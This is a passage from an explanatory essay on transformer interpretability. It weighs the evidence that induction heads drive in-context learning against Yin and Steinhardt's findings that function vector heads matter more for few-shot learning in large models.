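2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head searches for a position with that record. It finds "Dursley", attends to it and raises its logit.

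The same procedure works for any pair of tokens. The second head's keys depend on what the first head wrote, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to carry it out.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and must raise that token's logit. This definition works in models of any size, but it doesn't cover what the head does on other inputs. In the indirect object circuit, Induction Heads attend from the second "John" to "went", as the mechanism implies. But later heads use their output as a pointer to the first "John", and predicting "went" would not help with the task.

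Literal copying by the induction circuit is well established. Elhage and colleagues traced both of the circuit's heads in the weights of two-layer models without MLP layers. The indirect object circuit failed three strict tests, and the induction circuit in one of these two-layer models passed two of them. The standard description of the induction circuit is still too simple, since Redwood Research had to let the induction head match several tokens before the description recovered most of a two-layer model's performance.

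### Six arguments for a wider claim

Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads drive most *in-context learning*, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. Their hypothesis includes "fuzzy" induction, in which a head matches tokens that are similar rather than identical. They studied 34 transformers and made six arguments:

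1. *Timing.* In-context learning jumps from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss) early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads form in the same period. One-layer models, which can't form them, improve very little.
2. *Changing the architecture.* A small modification lets each key include information about the previous token, so that one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models then acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquire it sooner.
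3. *Ablation.* In small models with attention only, almost all in-context learning comes from induction heads.
4. *Range.* Heads that copy literally also seem to take part in much more abstract kinds of pattern matching.
5. *Plausibility.* The mechanism known from small models could extend naturally to fuzzy matching.
6. *Continuity.* Many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, so the mechanism is probably the same.

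A gain of 0.4 nats means the right token is, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as probable. The errors that appear during the jump also fit the account. On the first page of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The paper grades its own evidence, which is rare. This is the overall table, with the strongest argument for each case.

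| Induction heads account for | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the lower right grade seems generous. The researchers did not ablate their full-scale models, and they point out another possible explanation for the timing. Models may learn to combine layers at that point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. The jump would then look the same even if induction heads contributed little to it.

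The architecture experiment is better evidence against this rival explanation than its "medium" grade suggests, at least for small models. A one-layer model can't combine attention heads from different layers, so its improvement must have another cause. In deeper models the modification only makes the jump happen earlier, which fits both explanations, so Olsson and colleagues grade this argument as weak for large models.

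### Few-shot learning depends on other heads

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow". Literal copying can't produce this answer, because "slow" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task. A head's score is

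$$S=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a)[y]-f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $a$ the head's output, $\bar a$ the average, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ the model's output for the right answer $y$. Averaging removes most of the information about particular words, so a head scores highly if it conveys which task to do.

The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are correlated, however. A typical function vector head had a higher induction score than about 90–95% of all heads. Ablating the top induction heads therefore also removes some function vector heads, and earlier studies hadn't controlled for this.

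Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The difference between the effects of these two ablations grew with model size.

This is good evidence against the popular view that induction heads drive few-shot learning in large models. It doesn't directly refute Olsson and colleagues, who deliberately chose the loss-based measure and explained how it differs from few-shot learning. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. But mattering more than one other group of heads doesn't make them responsible for most of the effect.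 In the smallest models, neither group mattered more than random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the strong grade for small models with MLP layers.

A defender of the wider claim could reply that function vector heads are the fuzzy induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by their behaviour on random repeated sequences, and that test would miss a head that only matches by meaning. The scoring method counts against this reply, because a head that copies from a particular place in the prompt should lose most of its effect when its output is averaged over many prompts. But unless someone defines fuzzy induction precisely enough to test, almost any head that uses context could count as an example.

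The way the heads develop during training suggests another connection between induction heads and function vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them started as induction heads and lost that behaviour as their function vector scores rose, but no function vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step towards the more complex function vector mechanism. They also consider whether function vector heads combine induction with something else, but that view makes it hard to explain why function vector heads with low induction scores matter a good deal.

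The evidence therefore supports the copying mechanism and a large role for it in small attention-only models. It doesn't support the claim that induction heads are the main source of few-shot learning in large models, and whether they account for most of the loss-based measure in those models is still open. Researchers could settle that question by ablating increasing numbers of induction heads in large models and reporting what share of the 500th-token advantage remains, with random heads and function vector heads for comparison. Testing the stepping-stone idea requires an intervention during training. If researchers kept induction heads from forming and function vector heads still appeared on schedule, induction would not be a necessary stage.
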